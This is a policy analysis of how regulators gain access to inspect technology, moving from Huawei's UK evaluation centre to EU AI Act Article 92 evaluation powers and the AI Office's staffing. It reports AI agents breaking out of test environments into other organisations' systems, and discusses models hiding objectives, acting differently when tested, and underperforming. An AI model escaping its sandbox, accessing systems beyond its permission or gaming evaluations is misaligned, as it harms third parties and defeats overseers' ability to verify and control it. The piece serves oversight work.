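Huawei is a Chinese company whose equipment is used in Britain's telecommunications networks. The British government wanted to know whether the equipment put national security at risk, through a deliberate backdoor or flaws that any attacker could exploit. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which Huawei pays for, has examined the equipment since 2010, with dedicated, security-cleared staff who can read the source code. The centre is in Banbury, Oxfordshire, and belongs to Huawei's British subsidiary, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC)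 Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*.

An inspectorate that the inspected company owns and funds has a conflict of interest. Britain dealt with this by having outside bodies oversee the centre. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, reviews its technical competence. The accountants Ernst & Young have audited its ability to act independently of Huawei's headquarters. The Oversight Board uses this work to advise the government's National Security Adviser each year. In 2020 the NCSC found that the centre's capability had improved, and the auditors had no major concern, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. The centre also had its own permanent specialists, which NHTSA had lacked, and they had years to learn the code.

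In the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the Board advised that the centre's work gave assurance that risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, in its report on 2017–18, the Board wrote that the centre had again done the technical work that the NCSC required, but that it could now give "only limited assurance". The assessment changed because the inspectors had learned more about the product. The Board attributed its concerns to "the proper functioning" of the arrangements for inspection and oversight.

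The concerns were about how Huawei made its software. In 2019 the Board reported further significant problems in Huawei's engineering processes but did not blame the defects on interference by the Chinese state, according to Li and Soo in the *South China Morning Post*. The 2020 report described a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, according to Converge Digest. The Board had also seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei could complete its plan to fix the underlying defects. In 2021 the Board credited Huawei with considerable progress in some areas but found "no overall improvement" in software engineering and security quality over three years, according to Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear*.

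Inspectors can find a flaw and the company can repair it, but if the company's way of working keeps producing flaws, the next version will have new, undiscovered ones. The Board therefore wanted sustained evidence of better engineering, which only Huawei could produce and which HCSEC and the NCSC would then verify. A team with the skills, clearances and full code can still be unable to vouch for a product, because assurance about future versions depends on the company that makes them.

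Huawei, however, said in its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) that finding these issues was a sign that the arrangement was working properly. This is partly right, because a government that knows its assurance is limited can plan for failures in the equipment. The 2020 report still treated the risks as manageable, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no 'significant improvement' in Huawei's overall security practices*. But this benefit depends on people being told about the problems. The government has not published the annual report since 2021, and it is unclear whether the Board still writes one, according to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*.

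### Matching the inspected code to the network

The centre also had difficulty showing that the code it had inspected was the code running in British networks. Inspectors read source code, but the supplier installs a binary, which is the set of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from source code. If the installed binary came from different source code, the inspectors' findings would not apply to the network.

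To check that the equipment runs the source code she was shown, the inspector compiles the code herself and compares the result, bit by bit, with the file in the equipment. She needs the same compiler as the supplier, with the same settings, and the same versions of every outside component. Even then, a date that the compiler writes into the file can make two copies built from the same code differ. If the supplier has kept poor records and cannot repeat its own builds, the inspector cannot tell whether a mismatch comes from tampering or carelessness. She also has to repeat the check for each product and each update in use.

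Late in its study, NASA tested a closer match to the installed software. From mid-July its engineers built a runnable version of the throttle software from the same compiled pieces Toyota used in the 2005 Camry, leaving out only the operating system. In the tests they ran, this version behaved exactly as their simulations had predicted, but they had only about a month left and their results remained preliminary.

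### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

Code inspection carries over only partly to AI models. Inspectors can examine the code that trains and serves a model much as NASA examined Toyota's code and the Huawei centre examined Huawei's.

An inspector examining model weights has no equivalent of NASA's tools. Spin can check every possible behaviour of a small model of a program and so prove that it never breaks a rule, but no one can do that for a large language model. Weights also have no coding rules to be checked against. NASA could count how often Toyota had broken its own standards, and the Oversight Board could judge Huawei's engineering against good practice, before either had traced any accident or attack to a particular line of code. An AI inspector can judge a developer's procedures in this way, but not the weights.

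NASA never found a car that would repeatedly produce the fault, so its engineers had to reason about what might have happened. An inspector with a copy of an AI model is better off in this respect, because she can run it as often as she likes and save every answer. If she finds a dangerous answer, she can usually reproduce it, at least some of the time, and show it to the developer.

### Whether the tested model is the deployed one

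With AI models, the matching problem is whether the regulator tests the same model that the public uses. Matching the weights alone is easier than matching Huawei's code was, because weights don't have to be compiled. A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, which changes if even one bit of the file changes. A regulator could record the hash of the weights it tested and later ask for the hash of the weights in use.

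But the developer itself would calculate the second hash. Telecoms equipment sits in the network operator's buildings, where someone can copy the software it runs. A closed AI model runs on servers that the developer owns or rents, so the regulator must send inspectors there or take the developer's word. An honest developer may also fail the check. Companies often serve a compressed version of a model, with its weights rounded to fewer digits to save memory, and this version has a different hash even if it behaves almost identically.

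Even matching weights would not be enough, because a developer can change the system prompt, filters, tools and settings without changing the weights. Some services also send different requests to different models. A useful record of what the regulator tested would therefore have to list all these parts and their versions.

A regulator can also compare behaviour. She sends the same prompts to the tested copy and to the public service, and checks whether some type of answer is more common in one than in the other. If the true rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of answers she needs from each version is roughly

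$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The two constants give her an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. She needs about 2,300 answers from each version to tell a harmful-answer rate of 1% from one of 2%, and about 23,500 from each to tell 0.1% from 0.2%.

She will still miss any difference her prompts do not reveal. The comparison also fails if the developer recognises her account and treats it differently. Buying ordinary accounts under other names would make her harder to recognise.

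Some mismatch between the version tested and the version released is deliberate. Customers don't get the helpful-only or fine-tuned versions that reveal most about a model's abilities. A regulator who tests those versions also has to test the public one to learn whether its safeguards hold, and has to state in her report which version produced each result.

An update can also end the match between the software that was inspected and the software in use. A car from 2005 mostly kept the software it left the factory with, and the owners of telecoms networks usually know when they install an update. An AI developer can replace the model or its filters overnight without users doing anything. A regulator that tests a model only once, before release, will therefore know little about the product six months later. A right of access also needs to require the developer to report changes and let the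 regulator test again.

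## The European Union's legal right of access

The European Union has the most detailed legal right of access to AI models now in force. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models and demand the access it needs to do so. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details and entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The EU has delayed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the delay does not directly affect the Commission's evaluation and access powers.

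### From questions to access

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to conduct an evaluation on either of two grounds. The office can check whether a developer complies with the Act if the information it gathered through formal requests is insufficient. It can also investigate a systemic risk, meaning one specific to the most capable models that could cause serious harm across the EU, for example to public health or security.

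The compliance ground covers every general-purpose model, but the AI Office must formally request information before using it. The request must state its purpose, the information wanted, the deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Office had to send these requests to be able to use the compliance ground later, because Article 92 counts only information gathered under Article 91.

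On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Even a developer that answers a request for information honestly can tell the Commission only what it knows.

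The systemic-risk ground does not require a request for information first, so it is the faster route for a dangerous new model. An investigation on this ground will often follow a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of up to 60 independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the panel to support an alert. But Article 92 mentions alerts only as a particular example, so the AI Office can act without one.

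On either ground, the AI Office must consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, but does not need its consent. The AI Office may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests, safeguards and procedures. The dialogue could help the AI Office learn which tools and model versions exist before it decides what to demand, but it also warns the developer that a demand is coming.

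The Commission then adopts a decision requesting access. The decision must give the legal basis, the purpose and the reasons, mention the fines, and specify the technical means, the parts of the model and the conditions of access. Neither text fixes a standard deadline. The Commission sets a deadline for each case. It can extend the deadline if the developer gives good reasons before it expires, taking into account whether the delay would harm the investigation.

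The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It may choose them through an open call, from a standing list, by public procurement, or directly from the scientific panel. Before appointing an expert, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, which matters because the people with the most experience testing leading models have often worked for the companies that make them.

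The developer can object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. (The clause refers to objections under paragraph 4 of the article, although they are in paragraph 5. A developer's lawyers may notice.)

### The penalty for refusing

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for intentionally or negligently failing to provide access at 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to developers with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million, while one with a turnover of €100 million risks up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. Accounts that give only the percentage, such as Bloomberg's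 *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, omit that small companies can be fined a larger share of their turnover.

It is less clear what happens if a developer keeps refusing. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment", which normally grows with each day of delay, but its operative sentence empowers the Commission only to impose fines. A rich company might choose to pay a single fine rather than give access to its weights.

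Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The draft regulation had allowed 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). If the Commission imposes a fine, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission's control over the market gives it a stronger sanction. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, it can request that a developer reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that does not comply faces the same maximum fine. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding instead of taking further action.

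Oddly, Article 93 sets a stricter condition for requesting risk mitigation than for restricting or recalling a model. The Commission can request measures to mitigate a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A restriction or recall need only be necessary and appropriate. On this wording, the Commission could request a model's withdrawal without first evaluating it, but could not request better safeguards against a systemic risk.

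*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier raised the possibility of recalls "in extreme cases" in September 2026. A developer can switch off a model running on its own servers, but a recall would have little effect on weights people have already downloaded.

The Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings if it finds preliminary evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage. These measures may include keeping a model off the market.

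### What the Commission can demand

Article 2 of the Regulation lists kinds of access and some conditions the Commission can attach to them. Most of these address problems that arose in earlier experiments and inspections.

| Provision | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Interface (API) | A rare behaviour may take tens of thousands of queries to find |
| Internal access | Customers never see some useful versions, such as a model without refusal training |
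| Source code | Outputs alone do not show what training rewarded, or whether every request passes through the filters |
| Model weights | Only fine-tuning may reveal an ability that the developer has suppressed |
| Hosting infrastructure | The model in use may differ from the model tested |
| Inspecting and modifying the system's state | Prompts cannot directly reveal or change what happens while the model works on an answer |
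| Access up to employee level and beyond | The regulator may not know which internal tools exist |
| Minimum performance, latency and throughput | A slow connection can prevent a thorough test |
| Disabling of logs | A developer that sees the test questions can prepare for them |

Access to the hosting infrastructure helps with the matching problem from the Huawei case. An inspector with this access can calculate the hash of the weights in use herself and check which filters and system prompt are running. She could also check whether the environment in which a company tests its agents is sealed off from the internet.

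The Regulation does not define "internal access" or "system state". A developer could argue that "system state" means only the conversation, the system prompt and any files the model has open. The Commission would probably want it to include activations, since they change as the model works. The Commission could avoid this argument by naming activations in its decision.

Article 2 does not mention fine-tuning, log-probabilities, gradients or training data. The first three cause little difficulty, because anyone who can run the weights with suitable software can fine-tune the model and compute its log-probabilities and gradients. Training data is harder because Article 92 grants access to "the general-purpose AI model", and a developer could argue that this does not include the data used to train it. The Commission can reply that the list only gives examples of what access "may include", and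 that employees can see the data. It can also request information about the data under Article 91. But a description would not let an auditor search the data itself, and in the experiments on hidden behaviour the training data was sometimes the most useful thing an auditor could have.

The employee-level provision is probably the most valuable item on the list, because it lets a regulator ask for whatever the developer's own researchers use, including tools the regulator has never heard of and so could not request by name. However, a company that lets very few employees handle the weights can claim that its normal level of access is low. The Regulation addresses this by providing that access "is not limited to" employee levels.

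The provision on speed may look minor, but it can decide whether a test is possible at all. Suppose an evaluator wants to run an agent through $n$ tasks, each producing $L$ word-pieces of text. If the model writes $v$ word-pieces per second and the developer allows $k$ tasks to run at once, the time needed is roughly

$$t \approx \frac{nL}{vk}.$$

An evaluation of 500 tasks, each using 200,000 word-pieces, takes 23 days over one connection running at 50 word-pieces per second, and about 11 hours over 50 such connections. The number of connections determines throughput, the total work done per hour. Latency, the delay before each answer, matters more when an agent takes hundreds of short steps, because the delay recurs at every step. Article 2 also forbids technical or other constraints that "materially impede" an appropriate evaluation, so a developer could not provide the right kind of access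 but make it too slow to be useful.

The power to disable logging covers logs that could track the Commission's access, "to the extent necessary" to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that kept the Commission's prompts could train its next model to pass the same tests. Some prompts may also be sensitive, for instance if they contain details about weapons.

But turning off the logs would make it harder for a company to detect theft and for investigators to reconstruct what an agent did. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had accessed other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Nobody could do such a review without records. If the Commission has the developer's logs turned off, it should keep its own, especially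 when it tests agents. It would also struggle to confirm that logging had stopped on someone else's servers.

### "Appropriate to the objectives"

Article 2 limits this access to what is "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The Commission must state its purpose in the request, so the developer, and later a court, can check whether the access requested fits that purpose.

If the Commission's purpose is to find out whether customers can get instructions for a weapon from a chatbot, it needs to query the public product many times, and perhaps a version without filters for comparison. It would struggle to justify demanding the weights. If it wants to know whether the developer has removed the dangerous knowledge or only hidden it, it has good reason to demand fine-tuning access. Even then, it may not need a copy of the weights if the developer can offer fine-tuning through an interface.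 EU courts generally ask whether a less intrusive measure would have worked as well, and they would probably ask that here.

The limit is hard to work within when the regulator does not know what it is looking for. For example, an evaluator searching for a hidden objective cannot say in advance which part of the model to examine. The Commission could state a broad purpose, such as finding out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and explain why this requires activations or training records. A list of specific questions, each matched to the access it needs, would be easier to defend than one general demand.

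The wording may also make repeated testing harder. The Commission requests access for a particular evaluation, and neither text gives it a permanent connection to every model. The Regulation does allow the Commission to set the methods and duration for sharing information in "real or near real-time" through an API. It might use this to follow a model through several updates, but it would have to explain why the evaluation was continuing.

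### Leaks and trade secrets

Developers objected to broad access before the Commission adopted the Regulation. BSA (2026), a trade association for business software companies, put the scope of the access powers first among its concerns about the draft. CCIA Europe (2026), another technology trade association, called for "significant improvements". The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the broad powers. It noted that the draft added weights and hosting infrastructure, which the Act does not name, and both remained in the final text.

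The security objection is serious. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A thief could run it without the developer's filters and train away its refusals, and nobody could undo the theft. A regulator that kept copies of several companies' models would be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services. A leak would cost the developer profits and could also spread the dangerous abilities that the regulator was trying to assess.

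The trade-secret objection concerns knowledge as well as files. Maienza's *Trade secrets in the AI era* explains that an AI system's competitive advantage often lies in how the developer trained it, not in its source code. An expert who has read a company's training methods will remember some of them when she next advises a competitor.

The law protects sensitive information partly through duties of secrecy. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a general pattern in which sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality. Under the Regulation, the Commission must assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing her, and it can dismiss her if they lapse. She must also observe the EU treaties' rule of professional secrecy, even after her work ends.

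These duties have gaps. The Regulation requires "appropriate security protocols" but names no technical standard, which is a weak assurance for a file that a state might try to steal. Article 3, which governs evaluators, also lacks a disclosure duty that applies to some other outsiders. Outside lawyers and experts who see the Commission's unredacted file on behalf of a company must tell the Commission if they join that company or a competitor within three years of the investigation.

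Companies can also overuse the objection. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that developers may claim trade secrecy for basic functions of a system and so obstruct the Act's transparency duties. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, the Commission can ask a company to justify its confidentiality claim for each document, and may treat the information as non-confidential if the company does not. This rule makes it harder for a company to claim that everything is secret, but it does not protect weights from theft.

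Much of the remaining risk depends on where the evaluation takes place. Under Article 2, the Commission can choose among several arrangements, each of which makes part of the evaluator's work harder.

If the evaluator works through an interface to the developer's own servers, no copy of the model leaves the company. But she has to trust that the answers come from the right model. She can also use only the methods the developer has built into the interface, so she may have to wait for the company's engineers to add a new technique. The developer can see her tests unless it has really stopped logging.

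An evaluator who works on the company's premises can use the weights directly and question the staff who trained the model, as NASA's engineers questioned Toyota's. But her work is slower and less independent, because the company controls the building and the computers. Few colleagues can join her, and experts elsewhere cannot easily repeat her work. Article 92 does not expressly give the Commission a right to enter premises, and many developers rent their servers from another company, so a visit may need the consent of both the developer and that company.

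A secure enclave protects the secrets of both sides. It is an isolated part of a computer whose hardware encrypts data in use, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The developer loads the weights, the evaluator loads her tests, and the enclave releases only the results that both have agreed on. It can also produce a signed record of which weights it ran. The main drawback for the evaluator is less flexibility, because she has to prepare her software in advance and may not be able to follow up an unexpected result. The agreed results may have to exclude raw activations, which can reveal information about the weights. Both sides must trust the chip maker, and an enclave is harder to build for a large model because the model needs many chips working together.

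Putting a copy of the model on the Commission's own computers gives evaluators the most freedom but also creates the greatest security risk for the developer. For most purposes, evaluators could fine-tune the model and examine its activations on the developer's servers, with visits to check the infrastructure. This would meet the security objection and still allow the most useful tests. The Commission has a case for demanding a copy if it has evidence that the developer is manipulating the results.

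### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Some trade agreements stop governments from demanding source code, mainly so that companies do not have to give up their technology to enter a market. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids making source code a condition for importing, selling or using software. It makes an exception for regulators who need the code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, provided they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. The EU's agreements with Japan and Britain also ban source-code demands, with exceptions. The British agreement includes one for regulators protecting the public's safety online.

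Article 92 fits exceptions of this kind fairly well, because each request concerns one model and must state its purpose. A law that made every developer deposit its code before release would be harder to defend. American developers also could not rely on the British or Japanese clauses unless a subsidiary in one of those countries owned the software. Such clauses may not cover weights, because they protect the source code of software and sometimes the algorithms expressed in it, and weights are neither in the ordinary sense.

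### What remains untested

The Commission has not announced any decision requesting access to a model under Article 92. It has sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps as late as January 2027. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

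The most important open question is whether the right covers models that are not yet on the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" (annotated text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*). Article 92 covers only models that meet this definition, so the Commission seems to have no right to demand access while a developer is still building and testing a model.

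According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Lawyers dispute this. Hardwareluxx notes that the Act's research exemption does not cover tests under real-world conditions. This gives the Commission some support, although a developer could reply that it never meant to run such a test. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

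Even if the Commission wins this argument, it will gain access only after something has gone wrong. The power to keep a model off the market through interim measures does not solve this problem. An implementing regulation cannot widen the Act, and the Commission would need evidence of an infringement, which it could hardly get from a model it had no right to examine.

On the narrow reading, the AI Office cannot demand access to a model before the day of its release. If it gave the developer two weeks to provide access and then tested for the 20 business days that the Code of Practice suggests, it would finish six weeks after release. It can test earlier only if the developer agrees. A developer can also keep a model out of the EU, which would leave the Commission with no clear right to examine it even if the model could still harm Europeans.

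No court has yet ruled on these powers. A developer could challenge an access decision by arguing that the Regulation goes beyond the Act, which does not mention weights. The Commission has the better argument, because Article 92 grants access to "the model" and the weights are its main part. A developer might do better to argue that the Commission asked for more than its stated purpose required, or that it relied on the compliance ground without first showing that the answers to its questions were insufficient.

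A challenge in the EU courts does not normally suspend a decision, but a judge can suspend it to prevent serious and irreparable harm. A developer told to hand over its weights could plausibly argue for suspension, because a leak could not be undone. If the judge suspended the demand, the developer could easily have replaced the model before the case ended, since companies replace their leading models within months. The Commission would reduce this risk by asking for tests on the developer's own servers, because the claim of irreparable harm would then be much weaker.

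## The staff and tools of the EU AI Office

Once the Commission has access to a model, most of the testing would fall to A3, one of the AI Office's six units. A3 checks how developers of the most capable models assess and reduce systemic risks. It had 37 staff when the new powers began in August 2026, according to tportal, a Croatian news site that drew on reporting by Politico.

### The size of unit A3

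Other counts from that summer are close. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36. Dagens PS, a Swedish business site, cites an AI researcher's estimate of about 35, in an office of about 145. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that Commissioner Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI safety unit, another name for A3, had over 40 staff.

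McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, appears to contradict these figures, reporting that the AI Office was expanding by 38 people who would monitor AI companies. The article probably describes the existing A3 unit, which is close to that size. If all 38 people were new, the unit would have doubled.

Virkkunen also said that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That means at least 20 or so people could run or supervise a test. The unit also needs lawyers, because a developer may challenge an access decision in court. Cybersecurity expertise is useful for investigating agents that break out of their test environments, but less useful for judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or whether it is performing below its real ability.

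The Commission does not name its junior officials, but reporters have identified a few. According to Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, was the first to join the safety unit, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from Britain's AI Security Institute. Simon Möller, who leads on AI safety, used to work for Google. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as an outside contractor, joined in early 2025 and has already left. In a unit of this size, one such departure can remove much of the expertise on a subject.

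The unit also had no permanent head for its first year and a half, so Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, ran it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in December 2025 that Matthieu Delescluse would take over. Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of EU telecoms policy, including roaming charges, but no direct experience in AI safety, according to tportal. This may not matter much if he has good technical staff and a strong scientific adviser.

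The post of lead scientific adviser stayed empty even longer. The adviser leads the Office's scientific work on general-purpose models, focusing on testing, according to Euronews (2025). Applications closed in December 2024, and the Office filled the post only around the time enforcement began, some 20 months later. It chose Alessandro Abate, a professor of verification and control, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. Verification researchers try to prove that a system meets its specification, so his training in asking exactly what a test has established should be useful to a regulator.

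### Pay and hiring

In 2025 the Office advertised jobs at $55,000 to $120,000 a year, with very little tax to pay. According to Transformer, technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars, over eight times the top of that range. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the Office's salaries would count as good in almost any other sector but don't compete with what AI experts can earn. The EU's rigid pay scales leave little room to offer more.

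Higher pay would not solve all of this. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is political pressure to balance their nationalities across the 27 member states. Britain's institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical posts and pays more than the civil service usually does. It had about 90 technical staff by August 2025, and at least two people left the AI Office to join it that year. According to tportal, Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain wants the Commission to offer secure contracts and direct channels of communication as well as competitive pay.

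The EU AI Office appears to be recruiting slowly. In the autumn of 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. In August 2026 it had about 145.

The Office's duties have grown beyond the models themselves to include AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, according to Mondaq. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported a plan to hire 53 people for this wider enforcement role and for a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies try out AI systems under supervision. Those hires might not give A3 any more people who can test a model.

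Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models, according to Lawfare. The article does not include the calculation, so it is hard to tell how much the figure depends on the number of models, the depth of the tests or the legal work. Other estimates are similar. Dagens PS reports that the work will probably take more than 150 people, and Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 for at least 200 in the safety and compliance units together. These figures are all judgements by people in the same policy debate, who may well have influenced one another.

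Even so, to grow from 37 to 160 people by the start of 2030, the unit would have to add about 35 a year, almost as many as it has added in total since 2024.

### Outside experts and contractors

The Commission can also draw on outside experts. In June 2026, two months before its powers began, it appointed the scientific panel, whose 60 members advise the Office on systemic risks and how to evaluate models. The Commission says they serve renewable 24-month terms and most of them work in universities. The members include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Code of Practice's safety chapter. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

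The Commission can partly avoid the citizenship rule by using the panel. It allowed up to three members from any one country, and chose people from the EU, the United States, Canada, Britain, China and Australia. It would have struggled to hire most of the non-EU members as officials.

But panel members have other jobs. If each gave the Office ten days a year, the whole panel would supply 600 working days, or slightly less than three full-time employees. That would be enough time to review a test plan or question a developer's method, but not to run long evaluations of several models. On 9 October, about three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

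The Commission's list of panel members, last updated in November, includes Abate, who now advises the AI Office. The list may be out of date. If it is correct, Abate has a role both in the Office's own assessments and on the panel that can alert the Office to risks it has missed, which raises a small question about independence.

For longer work, the Commission can appoint experts to carry out a specific evaluation or pay contractors. According to its AI Act service desk, it has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, and part of the tender covers the safety and security of AI agents. A contractor can build tests before any dispute begins, which saves time later. But qualified contractors are hard to find. Lawfare describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess the leading models as even thinner than the Office's own staff.

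The computing power the Office needs depends on where it tests models. If evaluators use the developer's servers, the Office mainly needs people who can write the tests and analyse the results. If the Commission demanded a copy of the weights, it would also need hardware able to run the model and staff to keep that hardware secure.

Information from people inside and around the companies may save the AI Office work. The Commission has opened a channel for whistleblowers and a tool for complaints, and businesses that build on a model can complain about its developer. If a small unit learned that a company had skipped a test, or that a filter didn't cover some customers, it would know where to look and wouldn't have to search the whole model.

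### Offers of access in spring 2026

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access to models. That May, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, which has strong hacking abilities. By then, Anthropic had met with the Commission several times about Claude Mythos Preview, which also has strong hacking abilities, but had not offered access.

The Commission was not ready to use OpenAI's offer immediately. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it had not decided who would get access, according to The Decoder. He named the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and DG Connect, the Commission department that includes the Office. When a journalist asked how these bodies would keep unauthorised people from getting access, Regnier said only that the Commission would take the necessary precautions. A developer whose model can break into computer systems would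 reasonably want a more specific answer.

Anthropic later made an offer, but to ENISA, according to Pisonero Hernández. ENISA would want to know what the model can attack and how Europe's networks should prepare, while the AI Office's job is to judge whether Anthropic has properly assessed and reduced the model's risks. ENISA supports DG Connect, so its findings might reach the Office, but they would not necessarily answer the Office's questions.

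A foreign government may also obstruct access to a model, and more staff in A3 would not solve that problem. Dagens PS reported in August that American export restrictions had halted Mythos because of concern about its cyber abilities. If such restrictions prevented a company from giving foreigners access to a model, an order from Brussels could force the company to break one law or the other.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos without any legal power to demand access. The Commission had no power to compel access in May either, so comparing the two cannot show whether expertise secures more access than legal powers do. But the Institute was well staffed and the Commission thinly staffed, which suggests that developers care about what testers can do for them. A company learns something when a skilled team finds a flaw before release, but it gains much less from giving access to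 an office that has not yet decided who will use it.

### The first requests for information

Once it had its powers, the Office began by sending formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents developers and he quotes the letter's heading ("Simple request for information"), and because 29 August was a Saturday. The later date may be when the news came out.

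Accounts also differ on who received which questions. According to Mondaq, one set went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered security, independent external evaluations and how they monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead says the replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, concerned safety and security. Mondaq's version is more detailed and more plausible, since few companies make models that fall under the systemic-risk rules.

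The difference affects the workload. If 30 companies had sent A3 their safety documents, it would have had fewer than two staff members for each company. The Commission was still reviewing replies on 11 October, about seven weeks after the date on Mätzler's letters.

By early December no demand for access to a model had been announced. The Office had held its new powers for only four months and had to read the answers first. It also told Soares, for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026), that it wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, argued that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

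Pressure from the US government, as well as a lack of staff, may make the Commission cautious. In July the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, and President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Even with four times as many evaluators, the Commission might hesitate to demand the weights of an American company's best model.

### Whether a right without staff works

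Some defenders of the EU's approach would say that the size of A3 matters less than it seems. A developer that fears a fine will behave better even if nobody inspects its model. The Office can find experts when a case needs them, and the law can require the developer, which already has the staff and computers, to produce the evidence.

Take the fear of a fine. Suppose a developer gains $G$ by breaking a rule, the fine is $F$, and the chance that the Commission proves the breach is $p$. If money is all the developer cares about, the threat works when

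$$pF > G.$$

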